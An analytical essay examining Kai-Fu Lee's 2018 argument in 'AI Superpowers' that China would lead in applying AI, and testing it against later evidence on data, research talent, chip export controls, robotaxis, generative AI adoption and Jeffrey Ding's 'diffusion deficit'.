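# Kai-Fu Lee on China's strengths in AI: the argument of "AI Superpowers" and how he revised it

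## What Lee argued in 2018

The computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee published *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* in September 2018. He argued that the United States led the world in discovering new methods of artificial intelligence (AI), but that China would lead in putting AI to use. He reasoned that the great discovery of the period was already public and what remained was to apply it. He thought China was better placed to do this because it had more data, harder-driving entrepreneurs, many competent engineers and a helpful government.

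Lee had worked on both sides of the Pacific. Born in Taiwan, he studied at Columbia University and took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 with a program that recognised continuous speech from any speaker. Earlier AI researchers had tried to write human knowledge down as rules. Lee's program instead estimated the sounds of English statistically, from recorded samples. Lee (2018), in *We Are Here To Create*, recalls that this line of work improved for about a decade and then stalled for want of data and computing power. He went on to lead speech projects at Apple, held posts at Silicon Graphics and Microsoft, and founded Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. According to AI Superpowers' *About the Author*, his official biography, that lab trained the great majority of China's AI leaders. He then ran Google China until 2009, when he left to start the investment firm Sinovation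 Ventures. (He has since founded an AI company of his own, 01.AI.)

Through Sinovation, Lee stood to gain if investors and customers came to believe that Chinese AI companies were about to lead. The Computer History Museum's *Kai-Fu Lee* puts the firm's funds at US$2.5 billion, and Lee told a New York audience in October 2018 that it invests almost only in China, with AI as its biggest area (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, 2018). Yin (2020), in *Book review*, raises this interest without doubting Lee's integrity, which seems about right. The interest doesn't make any of his premises false, and it can't explain why he conceded so much to American research, but it is a reason to check his praise for the kind of company he funds against other people's figures.

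The book is set in 2017. That May AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the Google-owned lab DeepMind, beat the 19-year-old Ke Jie, the best human player in the world. In the excerpt that the Asia Society published, Lee calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that alarmed the United States into the space race. Less than two months after Ke's last game, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives its three goals: to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead in some technologies and applications by 2025, and to lead in theory, technology and application by 2030. The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. It saw China's advantages as massive data and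 a huge demand for applications. Lee's assessment was similar, except that he did not forecast a Chinese lead in theory.

### Deep learning, data and computing power

Lee's argument depends on the discovery of deep learning, a way for computers to find patterns that nobody has spelled out. A deep-learning network has many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a number, called a parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Engineers give the network examples with known answers, such as past loan applications and whether each borrower repaid. They measure the error in the network's output and adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the network gives good answers on new cases.

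Those examples are the training data, and the network needs a lot of them. Lee compares this with how a person learns to recognise faces, which takes perhaps hundreds of examples, while a network would ideally have billions. The internet supplied examples on that scale because, as Lee (2018) points out in *The Four Waves of A.I.*, its users label data without meaning to. Each time a user clicks or buys, or doesn't, the network gets a label it can learn from. If the network has enough layers, engineers also no longer have to decide beforehand which facts matter. Lee's favourite example is a lending app whose network found that the charge left in a phone's battery correlates slightly with whether the borrower repays the loan.

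Computing power means the chips and machine time needed for the arithmetic, which may involve billions of parameters. Google had built large banks of machines working in parallel for its search engine, and its engineers found that they could train AI on them. Specialised chips followed. According to Lee, the neural networks of the 1980s were already on the right track and lacked mainly data and computing power.

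Lee also stressed that each trained system of 2018 worked only in a single domain with a measurable goal. AlphaGo could not play chess, and a network for approving loans could not allocate assets. This limit matters for his argument about countries because, if every use of AI needs its own data, engineers and trial and error, applying AI across an economy takes a very large amount of separate work, and a country with many people to do it has an advantage.

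### The argument, premise by premise

Lee thought that AI had gone through two transitions. The first was from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. In the age of discovery, whoever discovers a new method "has a huge edge", he said in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*. In the age of implementation, many practitioners know the methods, and the lead goes to whoever applies them fastest and most widely. Lee compared this to electricity. After Edison, thousands of engineers understood electricity well enough to build devices that ran on it, without needing Edison's talent.

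The second transition is from an age of expertise, when better systems came from more skilled scientists, to an age of data, when they come from having more data. According to Yin's summary of the book, a few mid-level engineers with much more data will usually produce a better algorithm than a world-class expert with less.

Readers tend to treat the two as one, but either could hold without the other. Discovery might have slowed while the best engineers still built the best products from the same methods, and in that world China's data would count for much less. Lee needs both transitions. Laid out as numbered premises, which is not how he presents it, his argument runs:

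1. No breakthrough on the scale of deep learning is coming soon.
2. With known methods, more data improves a product more than better scientists do.
3. China has more data.
4. China has enough competent engineers, tougher entrepreneurs, and a government that deploys first and corrects later.

So China will lead in applying AI.

Lee bases the first premise on the historical record. He counts one true breakthrough in about sixty years, and said at the event covered in Quartz's *There's only been one AI breakthrough* that the headlines about Go and cancer diagnosis report "mere applications" of it. Yet he also insisted, in *We Are Here To Create*, that nobody can predict further advances. Together, these remarks suggest that the premise is more a working assumption than a forecast: breakthroughs are rare and unpredictable, so it makes sense to plan without them. He had a second line of support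 in Voices in AI's *Episode 74*, where he fully agreed with the host's suggestion that industry might need 10 or 15 years to apply what was already known, even if all AI research stopped that day. Implementation would then be valuable for a long time whether or not a new method turned up, but that wouldn't mean it decides who leads.

The second premise is about data and talent. Once a company had people good enough to use the known methods, Lee expected more data to improve its AI more than hiring brilliant scientists would. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the way to better AI is "not to go hire three brilliant scientists" but to get more data if you can.

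Lee based the claim of "more data" in his third premise on three measures, which he gave IEEE Spectrum: how many users a company has, how alike they are, and how much it knows about each of them. He conceded that Google, being international, probably has more users than Tencent, the Chinese company behind the WeChat app, but argued that Tencent leads on the other two measures. Data from Estonia may do little for a product in India, whereas Tencent's users largely share a language, a culture and ways of paying. He also listed sixteen American services, from Facebook to PayPal, whose functions WeChat combines, so that one company sees far more of a person's day. He estimated that a Chinese company has roughly ten times the data of an equivalent American one, multiplying its larger number of users by the greater depth of its data on each.

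The fourth premise combines three claims, about engineers, entrepreneurs and government. Lee said China was "fully equipped with engineers to build AI products, but not to disrupt AI". He described a market so brutal that only adaptable entrepreneurs survive. In Yin's retelling, more than 5,000 companies in China copied the American group-buying site Groupon, and Meituan needed more than copying to become a multi-billion-dollar business. Lee put less weight on government money than many American readers did. As far as he knew, the 2017 plan came with no State Council funding. It set a tone, after which banks became more willing to buy AI software and local governments tried out projects, including roads and whole districts designed for driverless cars. Some such experiments fail, as he said most start-up accelerators had under an earlier plan. Officials accept that some people and industries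 will lose out from a new technology, and they allow it without waiting for a moral consensus. The programme of a September 2018 conference, O'Reilly (2018), uses the term "techno-utilitarian" for this attitude.

Yin reports that Lee names data, computing power and engineering talent as the three pillars of successful AI. But computing power is not among his four "building blocks" of an AI superpower, which are data, entrepreneurs, scientists and policy. The five factors in the O'Reilly programme also leave out chips, unless "tremendous capital" is meant to cover them. Lee seems to have assumed that a well-funded Chinese company could buy the computing power it needed, although the State Council had listed high-end chips among the country's gaps.

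### Leading in what?

"China will lead in AI" can mean at least four things, and Lee did not assert all of them. He clearly said China would lead in applications. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said it had "arguably" already "forged ahead monetizing and implementing", although its technology was "still substantially behind".

Lee also claimed that China led in profits, which required a further argument. The builders of a deep-learning system choose a goal for it to maximise, such as advertising revenue or minutes spent in an app. Lee compared this choice to a knob, and thought Chinese companies were much more willing to turn it towards money. His evidence was that the most valuable companies in speech recognition, machine translation, computer vision and drones were all Chinese, and that China had about fifteen "unicorns" (private companies worth over a billion dollars) waiting to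 go public, though he admitted he didn't know how many America had. Valuations reflect what investors hope a company will earn, so this evidence supports the claim about profits only weakly. In his interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, he denied that the contest was zero-sum, because each country's companies mostly built for different customers.

Lee said that the United States led in AI research, the opposite of what many people took from the book. *Kai-Fu Lee* (Zeringue, 2018) reprints part of a television interview in which Fareed Zakaria suggested that China would probably be ahead in AI. Lee immediately limited this to implementation and added that the United States "has been and is and will be ahead in the research".

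In *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, Chandler (2018) wrote in Fortune that, according to Lee, China would overtake the United States as the global leader in AI within a decade. The closest claim in the published excerpt is weaker, because it describes an opportunity and gives no date. Lee calls the skilful application of AI China's greatest opportunity to catch up with, "and possibly surpass", the United States.

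Still, Lee did much to encourage the stronger reading. When IEEE Spectrum asked why he believed that China would soon match or overtake the United States in "developing and deploying" AI, he listed China's advantages and did not dispute the word "developing". The book's website went further by reproducing, on its *About the Book* page, The Economist's summary that he thinks China "will crush Silicon Valley". Someone who had read only the website could fairly have reached Chandler's reading. The interviews support a narrower one, in which China leads in applications and probably in profits while the United States keeps its lead in research.

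### The escape clause

Even the narrower version of Lee's argument depended on an assumption. In the Council on Foreign Relations talk, just before he listed China's advantages, he said he was assuming that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming and that this "may very well be wrong". He was fairly confident that machines would not reach human intelligence within twenty years. But he thought it quite possible that some other invention would make a kind of machine learning "dramatically better", and in that case he expected the United States to be "in a leadership position". He said such breakthroughs were hard to predict. AI had produced one in sixty-two years, and another was possible in the next ten, but he didn't know how likely it was.

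Lee expected the successor to deep learning to come from America, partly because it had a much larger share of the very best researchers. American universities also attract talented students from around the world, many of whom stay, and he thought China could hardly imitate this. He also believed that technology companies had hired away the academics who were refining deep learning, leaving those who remained more committed than ever to finding its successor.

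Lee's thesis is therefore that China leads in applying AI unless a new method transforms machine learning, in which case the United States probably leads. He did not say for how long, but his scheme suggests that the American lead would last until enough engineers elsewhere had learned the new method. A second age of implementation would then begin, and China's strengths would matter again. But this holds only if the new method also depends more on data than on scientists. Lee's evidence for that second premise came from the AI of his day, so a breakthrough could undermine it as well as the first premise.

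Lee did not say how likely the condition was to hold, so the unconditional prediction that China will lead is no firmer than a guess about when the next breakthrough will arrive. Chandler's summary refers to a decade, which is almost exactly the ten-year period for which Lee declined to make that guess.

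## Did breakthroughs stop mattering, and does data decide?

In June 2017, fifteen months before *AI Superpowers* came out, Google researchers published a neural network design called the transformer. Earlier language networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time and tended to lose information from early in a long passage. A transformer processes the whole passage at once and calculates, for each word, how much weight to give every other word. This calculation splits easily across many chips, so engineers could train much larger networks on much more text. The American company OpenAI did so over several years and in November 2022 released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on one of these large language models. The Mercatus Center credits the transformer with making language models good enough for people to use.

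ChatGPT casts doubt on Lee's premise that no breakthrough on the scale of deep learning was coming soon. The Wire China printed a story, which its teller called apocryphal, about a senior Chinese official phoning Lee. The official asked why it was the Americans who had built ChatGPT if China was going to be the AI superpower.

### Breakthrough or scale

Lee could reply that this was the kind of new breakthrough for which he had made an exception. The transformer made one kind of learning far better, and the United States took the lead, as he had said it would if such a breakthrough came. In May 2024, seventeen months after ChatGPT's release, he said in an interview carried by Fortune (2024) that no Chinese chatbot had yet been good enough to give China its own ChatGPT moment.

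On this reading, ChatGPT doesn't refute Lee, but it leaves little for his main prediction to apply to. In October 2018 he told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that he had seen no breakthrough since deep learning, although the transformer was by then sixteen months old. Hardly anyone had grasped its importance, so he deserves little blame for missing it, but the oversight is more of a problem for the form of his argument. If people recognise breakthroughs only years later, nobody can tell at the time whether they are living in an age of implementation, and a forecast that holds only in such an age is not much use to an investor or a government.

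Alternatively, Lee could say that ChatGPT was deep learning on a larger scale. A transformer is still a deep-learning network, and engineers train it in much the same way as earlier ones. Lee himself told The Economic Club of New York (2024) that generative AI is "a fairly simple algorithm" that takes in the world's text and predicts the next word. This argument would preserve his premise about breakthroughs but weaken his thesis about China. Google had published the method, and Chinese engineers could read the paper as soon as anyone else. Lee expected China to win this kind of contest, in which the method is known and whoever applies it hardest gets a huge reward, but an American company won it.

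He explained why in *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World*, a talk he gave at Stanford in December 2025. Chinese researchers were excited about transformers, he said, but the big companies wouldn't pay for the chips because the technology had no proven use and earned nothing. Baidu and Alibaba had people working on it who never got the thousand or more chips they needed, and the first buyer on that scale was a government-backed institute in Beijing. Lee rightly sees this as more of the pragmatism he described in the book, though the book treated pragmatism as a strength and in this case it delayed China by the better part of five years.

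Lee's statements don't make clear which reading he prefers. According to TechNode (2023), he said in March 2023 that ChatGPT was a major breakthrough in deep learning and had brought on an era of "AI 2.0". Pandaily's *Sinovation Ventures Chairman Kai-Fu Lee Comments on ChatGPT*, reporting the same talk, describes AI 2.0 as following the deep learning breakthrough, which would mean he counted only one breakthrough. By the time of the Stanford talk, he listed deep learning, transformers and ChatGPT together as the big events of his field.

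The breakthrough reading seems the better one, because generative AI takes away much of the work in which large numbers of engineers were supposed to matter. Much of the value Lee saw in China's many engineers came from the need to build every application separately. He told the Economic Club that this need had "plagued" AI and that generative AI removes it. One large model can translate, write code and summarise a contract.

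### Who has the experts

Lee expected the next breakthrough to be American because the United States had more of the top experts. He told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that among perhaps a thousand "super experts" in the world, Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one. He said China had somewhat more of the hundred thousand regular experts and a lot more of the million "mini-experts". He was speaking off the cuff in round numbers and gave no source for them.

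Newer figures show an American lead, but a smaller one. A later Council on Foreign Relations overview gives the United States forty notable AI models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. These figures count models rather than people, so they don't show that a ratio of ten to one has fallen to under three to one. The Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (September 2026) described the United States as having led for years in research and citations, with China catching up fast. The consultancy BCG (2026) still put America ahead overall, mainly because of its talent and capital.

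America's lead in talent is less secure than Lee's count suggests, because it depends on researchers continuing to move there. According to the same Council on Foreign Relations overview, China now trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Lee guessed in 2018 that the share of Chinese students who stayed in America after their studies had dropped from about 80 per cent to about 40.

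### Ten times the data

Lee worked out his tenfold estimate of China's data advantage in the same 2018 talk. He said a Chinese company has three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and records three to four times as much about each user. Multiplying the two figures gives nine to sixteen times the data, and Lee settled on ten.

The estimate assumes that both companies serve only their home markets. Even on that assumption, the ratio of Chinese to American users is closer to three than four, since China had about 800 million people online and the United States had about 330 million people, most of them online. But the largest American companies have most of their users abroad. In 2019 Facebook had 2.3 billion users and WeChat had 1.1 billion. With those numbers and Lee's figure for depth, WeChat would have 1.4 to 1.9 times Facebook's data.

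Lee offered no measurement of depth. He also assumed that ten times the data is worth about ten times as much, but it is usually worth less. In simple statistics, a sample ten times larger has about a third of the sampling error, and a lender learns more from its first million loans than from its tenth million.

Those user numbers come from Matt Sheehan, who wrote the fullest reply to the data argument, MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019). Sheehan compared data to labour: a country may have a great many workers, but what they can do matters as much as how many there are. He split data into five dimensions and judged each one. (The verdict of a tie on quantity is as South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage* reported it.)

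| Dimension | Meaning | Advantage | Sheehan's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of users | About even | Chinese companies grow faster at home; American ones reach more people worldwide |
| Depth | How much a company records about each user | China | Bike rides, meals and appointments all go through the phone |
| Quality | Accuracy, and storage in a consistent digital form | United States | American hospitals, companies and public offices digitised earlier; many Chinese datasets are inaccurate |
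| Diversity | Range of people and languages | United States | A mixed population and users all over the world |
| Access | Use of data from public spaces | China | City governments share camera feeds with companies |

Sheehan called his judgements relatively subjective, and he measured little apart from user numbers. In *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, an interview with the podcast aiproem, he says he worked "a little bit" with Lee on *AI Superpowers*. He also repeats his objection that big American companies have decades of well-structured records, while China never developed much of a market for the business software that produces them.

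Lee and Sheehan disagree most directly about diversity. Lee had counted the similarity of Tencent's users as an advantage, while Sheehan counts it as a weakness. Each is right about a different product. A company that sells only in China benefits from having similar users, but a face-recognition system trained on a billion Chinese faces may do badly in Norway or Ethiopia. "China has more data" can therefore mean several things, and which one matters depends on what a company is building and for whom.

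### Police cameras and face recognition

The best evidence that data did help Chinese companies comes from a single industry, facial recognition software. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) matched 7,837 Chinese firms in the industry with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A firm that works for a local police force can train its software on footage from that force's area, and some areas have many more cameras than others. The economists called a contract "data-rich" if the prefecture (a level of local government below the province) had more high-resolution cameras per head than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer.

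They used a triple-differences design, counting the new software products each firm registered before and after its first police contract, then comparing the increase after data-rich contracts with the increase after data-scarce ones. Both groups had won police work, so the effects of the money, prestige and connections that come with any such contract should largely cancel out.

Over three years, the firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a gain equal to 20.2 per cent of their output before the contract. The estimate is imprecise, but its plausible range, about 0.8 to 2.9 products, excludes zero. For government software the gain was 2.9 products, or 51.9 per cent. Firms with data-rich contracts were older and better funded from the start. But the gap between the two groups had not been widening before the contracts, and the result barely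 changed when the economists controlled for age, funding and past output.

This careful work makes it likely that police data contributed to China's strength in face recognition, but it supports Lee less than it might seem to. Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese firms with one another, so they could not determine how much of any lead over American firms came from data. They counted products and did not test how well the software recognised faces. The footage came from the state, whereas Lee's tenfold estimate was about what consumers do on their phones. They also did not test Lee's premise about the value of more data compared with better scientists.

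### What language models learn from

Lee told the Economic Club in 2024 that his slogan "data is the new oil" held for generative AI as well as for the older kind. Language models do need enormous amounts of text, but the data that Chinese companies have more of is mostly records of what users do, such as ordering lunch on WeChat, which teach a model little about subjects like chemistry. In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word in a text. The text itself supplies the right answer, so no user has to click or buy anything. This text comes largely from websites, books and published code, which companies in either country can collect.

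By December 2025 Lee was drawing this distinction himself. In *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* he said that America may have more text suitable for training language models than China does. He said China's advantage lay in "closed loop" data, which an app collects from its users' behavior and uses to improve, and that this was the data he had meant in the book. His best example was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance is a good example, but it supports a narrower claim than the one he made in 2018, when he concluded from the tenfold estimate that an equally skilled Chinese company would build better AI.

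Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* still lists data as a possible Chinese advantage, partly because Chinese companies face looser laws and fewer barriers to using content from around the world. That may be so, but this advantage would come from greater freedom to copy public text, and it wouldn't depend on how many people use WeChat.

Later stages of training can depend on users even less. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem such as a proof or a piece of code, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model generates its own training data, so the training mainly requires computing time. Lee credited the Chinese company DeepSeek with finding a new way to do this. Sheehan had seen the possibility in 2019, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against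 itself. He wrote in the MacroPolo paper that if such methods spread, data could become less valuable and advanced chips and research talent more valuable, which is roughly what happened with language models.

### Computing power

Lee's book treats computing power as one of three pillars but ranks it below data for the time being, according to the summary in Consultant's Mind (2020). He also left out chips when he told IEEE Spectrum what now mattered in AI. He was not alone in this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI competition as a matter of data, algorithms and computing power, and notes how much attention the first two receive.

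Language models made it much harder to assume there would be enough computing power. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every word of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion words needs about 6 × 10²³ operations. A good chip in 2020 could sustain roughly 100 trillion operations a second, and at that rate one chip would need 190 years. A thousand of them would take about ten weeks, which is why it mattered so much that the Chinese giants would not buy that many.

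In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the machines for making them, without a licence, and it has revised the rules several times since. Lee had listed capital among China's advantages, but after the controls Chinese companies could no longer legally use it to buy the best chips. By May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and China had 15 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The controls explain only part of that gap, because American companies also spent far more.

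Some restricted chips still reach China despite the controls. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, a commentary of December 2026, says that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up with Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Some critics think the policy is making China stronger. Gordon (2026), in *'I told you so'*, reports the view of Rakesh Kumar, a professor who writes about chips, that the controls spurred China to build its own chip industry. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, agrees, and points to a $47 billion state chip fund launched in May 2024 and to Beijing's efforts to steer companies away from Nvidia. The controls probably did speed up China's chip development, but China would have spent heavily on high-end chips anyway, because the State Council had named them as a weakness in 2017.

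In March 2025, Lee called the controls a "double edged sword" that made things harder in the short term and forced Chinese firms to innovate, as The Kathmandu Post's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months* reports. In November 2026, he said in an interview covered by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, that it was a misconception that the controls are the main reason Chinese companies build models that need less computing power. He thought the companies were frugal because they exist to make money and do not much care about winning a race. The two remarks are compatible, since the controls could have made already frugal companies more so.

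Chinese companies were free to buy the chips between 2017 and 2022, before the controls, and mostly chose not to, which supports his account. His account fits the period since ChatGPT less well. A company that is frugal by choice doesn't need chips that American law forbids it to have, and if the $10 billion figure is anywhere near right, many Chinese buyers have wanted more computing power than they could legally get.

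## Does China lead in putting AI to use?

In *AI Superpowers*, Lee quantified his claim about applications. He divided the uses of AI into four waves, scored China against the United States in each as of 2018, and forecast what the scores would be five years later.

Internet AI, the first wave, learns from what people do online and picks what to show them next. Lee's example was Toutiao, a Chinese news app with almost 120 million daily users. Business AI looks for patterns in records that companies already keep. The Chinese lender Smart Finance, for example, uses an algorithm to decide on millions of small loans. Perception AI processes sights and sounds from the physical world. At one KFC restaurant in China, customers could pay by showing their faces to a camera. Autonomous AI adds movement, as in driverless cars and crop-spraying drones.

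| Wave | 2018, China–US | Forecast for 2023 | Something to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 50–50 | 60–40 | Users of recommendation apps |
| Business | 10–90 | 30–70 | Company spending on AI software |
| Perception | 60–40 | 80–20 | Accuracy and deployment of face recognition |
| Autonomous | 10–90 | 50–50 | Paid driverless rides; robots at work |

Brown (2021), in *The Four Waves Of AI*, lists the same scores, except that for business AI in 2018 he says only that America was ahead by a great margin. The last column is not Lee's. Lee didn't say whether a score such as 60–40 meant market share, profits, product quality or something else, so anyone testing the scores has to choose their own measures.

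The scores are less favourable to China than the book's reputation suggests. If all four waves count equally, China's average share is 32.5 per cent in 2018 and a forecast 55 per cent in 2023. If business AI counts double, the 2023 forecast is a tie. In October 2018, Lee told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that China was arguably already ahead in implementing AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 average. He may have been thinking mainly of internet companies, which were then making most of the money.

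### How the forecasts turned out

The forecast for internet AI looks about right. ByteDance, which makes Toutiao, also owns TikTok, which passed a billion monthly users in 2021. Instagram and YouTube copied its endless feed of short videos, so by 2023 American companies were following a Chinese design, though they still had more users worldwide. Much of the case for China also rests on this one company. Other Chinese apps, such as Baidu's, are huge mainly at home. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's results, says the app had 604 million monthly users in September 2026.

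Lee expected a large American lead in business AI, and there is one, but its size depends almost entirely on the measure. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, by the journalist Lee Shih Ta, reports that private investment in AI is 20 times higher in the United States than in China. That is a split of about 95–5 in America's favour, worse for China than the 2018 score. But this measures money going into AI companies, and Kai-Fu Lee's forecast was about what ordinary companies do with AI. A McKinsey survey in March 2025 found that use was almost equal, at 56 per cent in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, which collects this and other surveys, also notes that Chinese companies have been slow to move to cloud computing, which makes it harder to roll out and upgrade software across many firms. Kai-Fu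 Lee's forecast of a 70–30 American lead falls between the two measures, and neither shows that he was wrong.

Perception AI was China's strongest wave in 2018. In a BCG interview that year, *How AI Will Reshape Companies, Industries, and Nations*, Lee said four Chinese computer vision companies led the world in implementing it. Chinese developers also took the top places in that year's face recognition tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They have since shared those places with Japanese, European and American companies, so a four-to-one Chinese lead in accuracy is hard to defend. A lead in deployment is much more likely. Chinese police forces bought face recognition on a large scale, while San Francisco barred its city departments from using it in 2019. But that gap reflects what governments will buy and allow as much as what companies can build. Perception AI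 also covers speech, and Lee's first example of it in the BCG interview was an American product, the Amazon Echo speaker.

Driverless taxis allow a better test because ride counts are published. Baidu's Apollo Go launched China's first fully driverless taxis in July 2022. The closest comparable figures come from 2024, a year after Lee's horizon. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, reached 100,000 paid rides a week that year, according to Ride AI's *Waymo Hits +100K Weekly Rides*. CleanTechnica's *Apollo Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers* (2026) reports that Apollo Go gave 3.4 million rides in the last quarter of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. That implies roughly 87,000 a week in late 2024. Waymo was growing fast, so the split probably leaned American, but Lee's forecast of 50–50 was close. It was the best of his four forecasts,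 and a bold one given the starting point of 10–90.

For a while Baidu was only months behind Waymo. At the end of October 2025 it announced 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, the same figure Waymo had reported that April, according to CNBC's *China’s Baidu says weekly robotaxi rides hit 250,000*. Waymo's lead then grew, and by June 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week with 3,500 cars, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). The ranking Axios describes puts Baidu's Apollo Go and two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, in the three places after Waymo, well ahead of Tesla.

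Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles, or about 54 million kilometres, in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Apollo Go's cars covered about 34 million kilometres worldwide. Distance overstates Waymo's lead, since nearly half of its Californian miles had no passenger on board. But Waymo also gave about 357,000 rides a week in California that September, well above Apollo Go's worldwide weekly average of about 260,000 at the end of 2025.

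Waymo's advantage seems to be the size of its fleet. Its June figures work out to about 20 rides per car per day, while S&P Global (2025) reports an average of 23 for Pony.ai's newest cars in Guangzhou. A Chinese company with enough cars and permits could therefore catch up quickly, but it would have to do so outside the United States. WeRide won permission to carry passengers in California, but the federal government was considering a ban on Chinese connected vehicles at the time.

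The figures for robots favour China much more. In 2024 Chinese factories had 2,027,200 robots in operation and American factories had 393,700, according to CSIS, a ratio of more than five to one. Robot counts measure automation better than AI, because many factory robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements and learn nothing. China also has far more factory workers, so its lead per worker is much smaller. Humanoid robots are closer to what Lee meant by autonomous AI. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the humanoid maker UBTECH to bring its machines into local car supply chains, according to Harvard D3. The company's 4,091 patent filings are evidence of invention, but only weak evidence of how many humanoids do useful work.

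### The wave that Lee left out

Generative AI, the largest development since the book, dominated 2023, the year Lee's forecasts were for, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of his four waves. A chatbot shares features with the first three because it reaches people over the internet, does office work for companies, and can interpret pictures and speech. But those waves differ mainly in whether their data comes from online behaviour, company records, or sensors, and generative models learned first from public text.

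Estimates of how many people in China use AI vary widely. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the country's official internet survey, counted 602 million Chinese people who had used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025. That was more than twice as many as a year earlier, China Innovation Watch reports. Microsoft's November 2025 estimate, which covers AI use of any kind, implies only about 150 million working-age users in China. Age limits can't explain a fourfold difference, so the two organizations must be counting different kinds of use.

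| Who measured, and when | What they counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| CNNIC, December 2025 (China); St. Louis Federal Reserve, November 2025 (US) | People using generative AI | 42.8% of population | 54.6% of working-age adults |

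The software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes also found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing the technology, although more Chinese ones were using it. A larger share of people use it in the United States, but China has more users in total. CNNIC's 42.8 per cent is a share of a population that includes children and pensioners. The figure from the St. Louis Federal Reserve, part of the US central bank, excludes them, so the gap between the two is smaller than it looks.

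Even an accurate count of AI users wouldn't show whose models they were using. The Wire China points out that anyone can download and adapt DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen, which makes their reach hard to measure. Airbnb's customer service relies on Qwen, for example, so a figure for American adoption partly reflects the success of a Chinese product.

### Ding's diffusion deficit

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the strongest objection to Lee's view. Ding separates innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce new inventions, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. He thinks China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is good at producing inventions but poor at spreading them. This is nearly the opposite of Lee's view that China trails in discovery and leads in application.

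To measure the deficit, Ding (2023), in *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups, innovation and diffusion. The quality of a country's top three universities counted as innovation, for example, and the strength of links between businesses and universities counted as diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group. China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation, just behind America's 11.9, and 47.2 for diffusion, compared with America's 26.9.

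Ding also cites an index of access to and use of information technology, on which China ranked 83rd in the world, 67 places behind the United States. Chinese businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots, smart sensors and key industrial software. He also counted the universities that met a minimum standard for training ordinary AI engineers, which was having at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities met it, compared with 29 Chinese ones. Between 2015 and 2019, American academics and companies co-wrote more than twice as many AI papers as their Chinese counterparts.

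Ding argues that the deficit matters because invention alone doesn't sustain growth. His essay *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) compares China with the Soviet Union, which by 1970 spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country. The Soviet Union pioneered technologies in many fields, but its factories did not adopt them widely, and productivity growth then slowed. American observers had been counting Soviet scientists and missed this.

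Some of these indicators are weaker than others. The university test counts published research, so it nearly measures invention again, and a college could train good engineers without passing it. The information technology ranking comes from a 2017 report, and Chinese technology has changed a great deal since. Averaging ranks also hides how far apart countries are, and Ding chose how to group the indicators. The United States also ranks worse at diffusion than at innovation, by 15 places, but China's gap is 33 places, and I doubt that grouping the indicators differently would erase all of it.

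Lee and Ding disagree less than they seem to, because they were looking at different parts of China. Lee wrote mostly about a few internet companies that brought new methods to hundreds of millions of people within months. Ding asks whether a small manufacturer in an inland province uses the same methods, though he accepts that mobile payments spread very fast in China. Business AI is the wave closest to what Ding means by diffusion, and Lee himself gave the United States nine points out of ten there. Ding's work does weaken the argument that what is true of China's internet companies is true of China as a whole.

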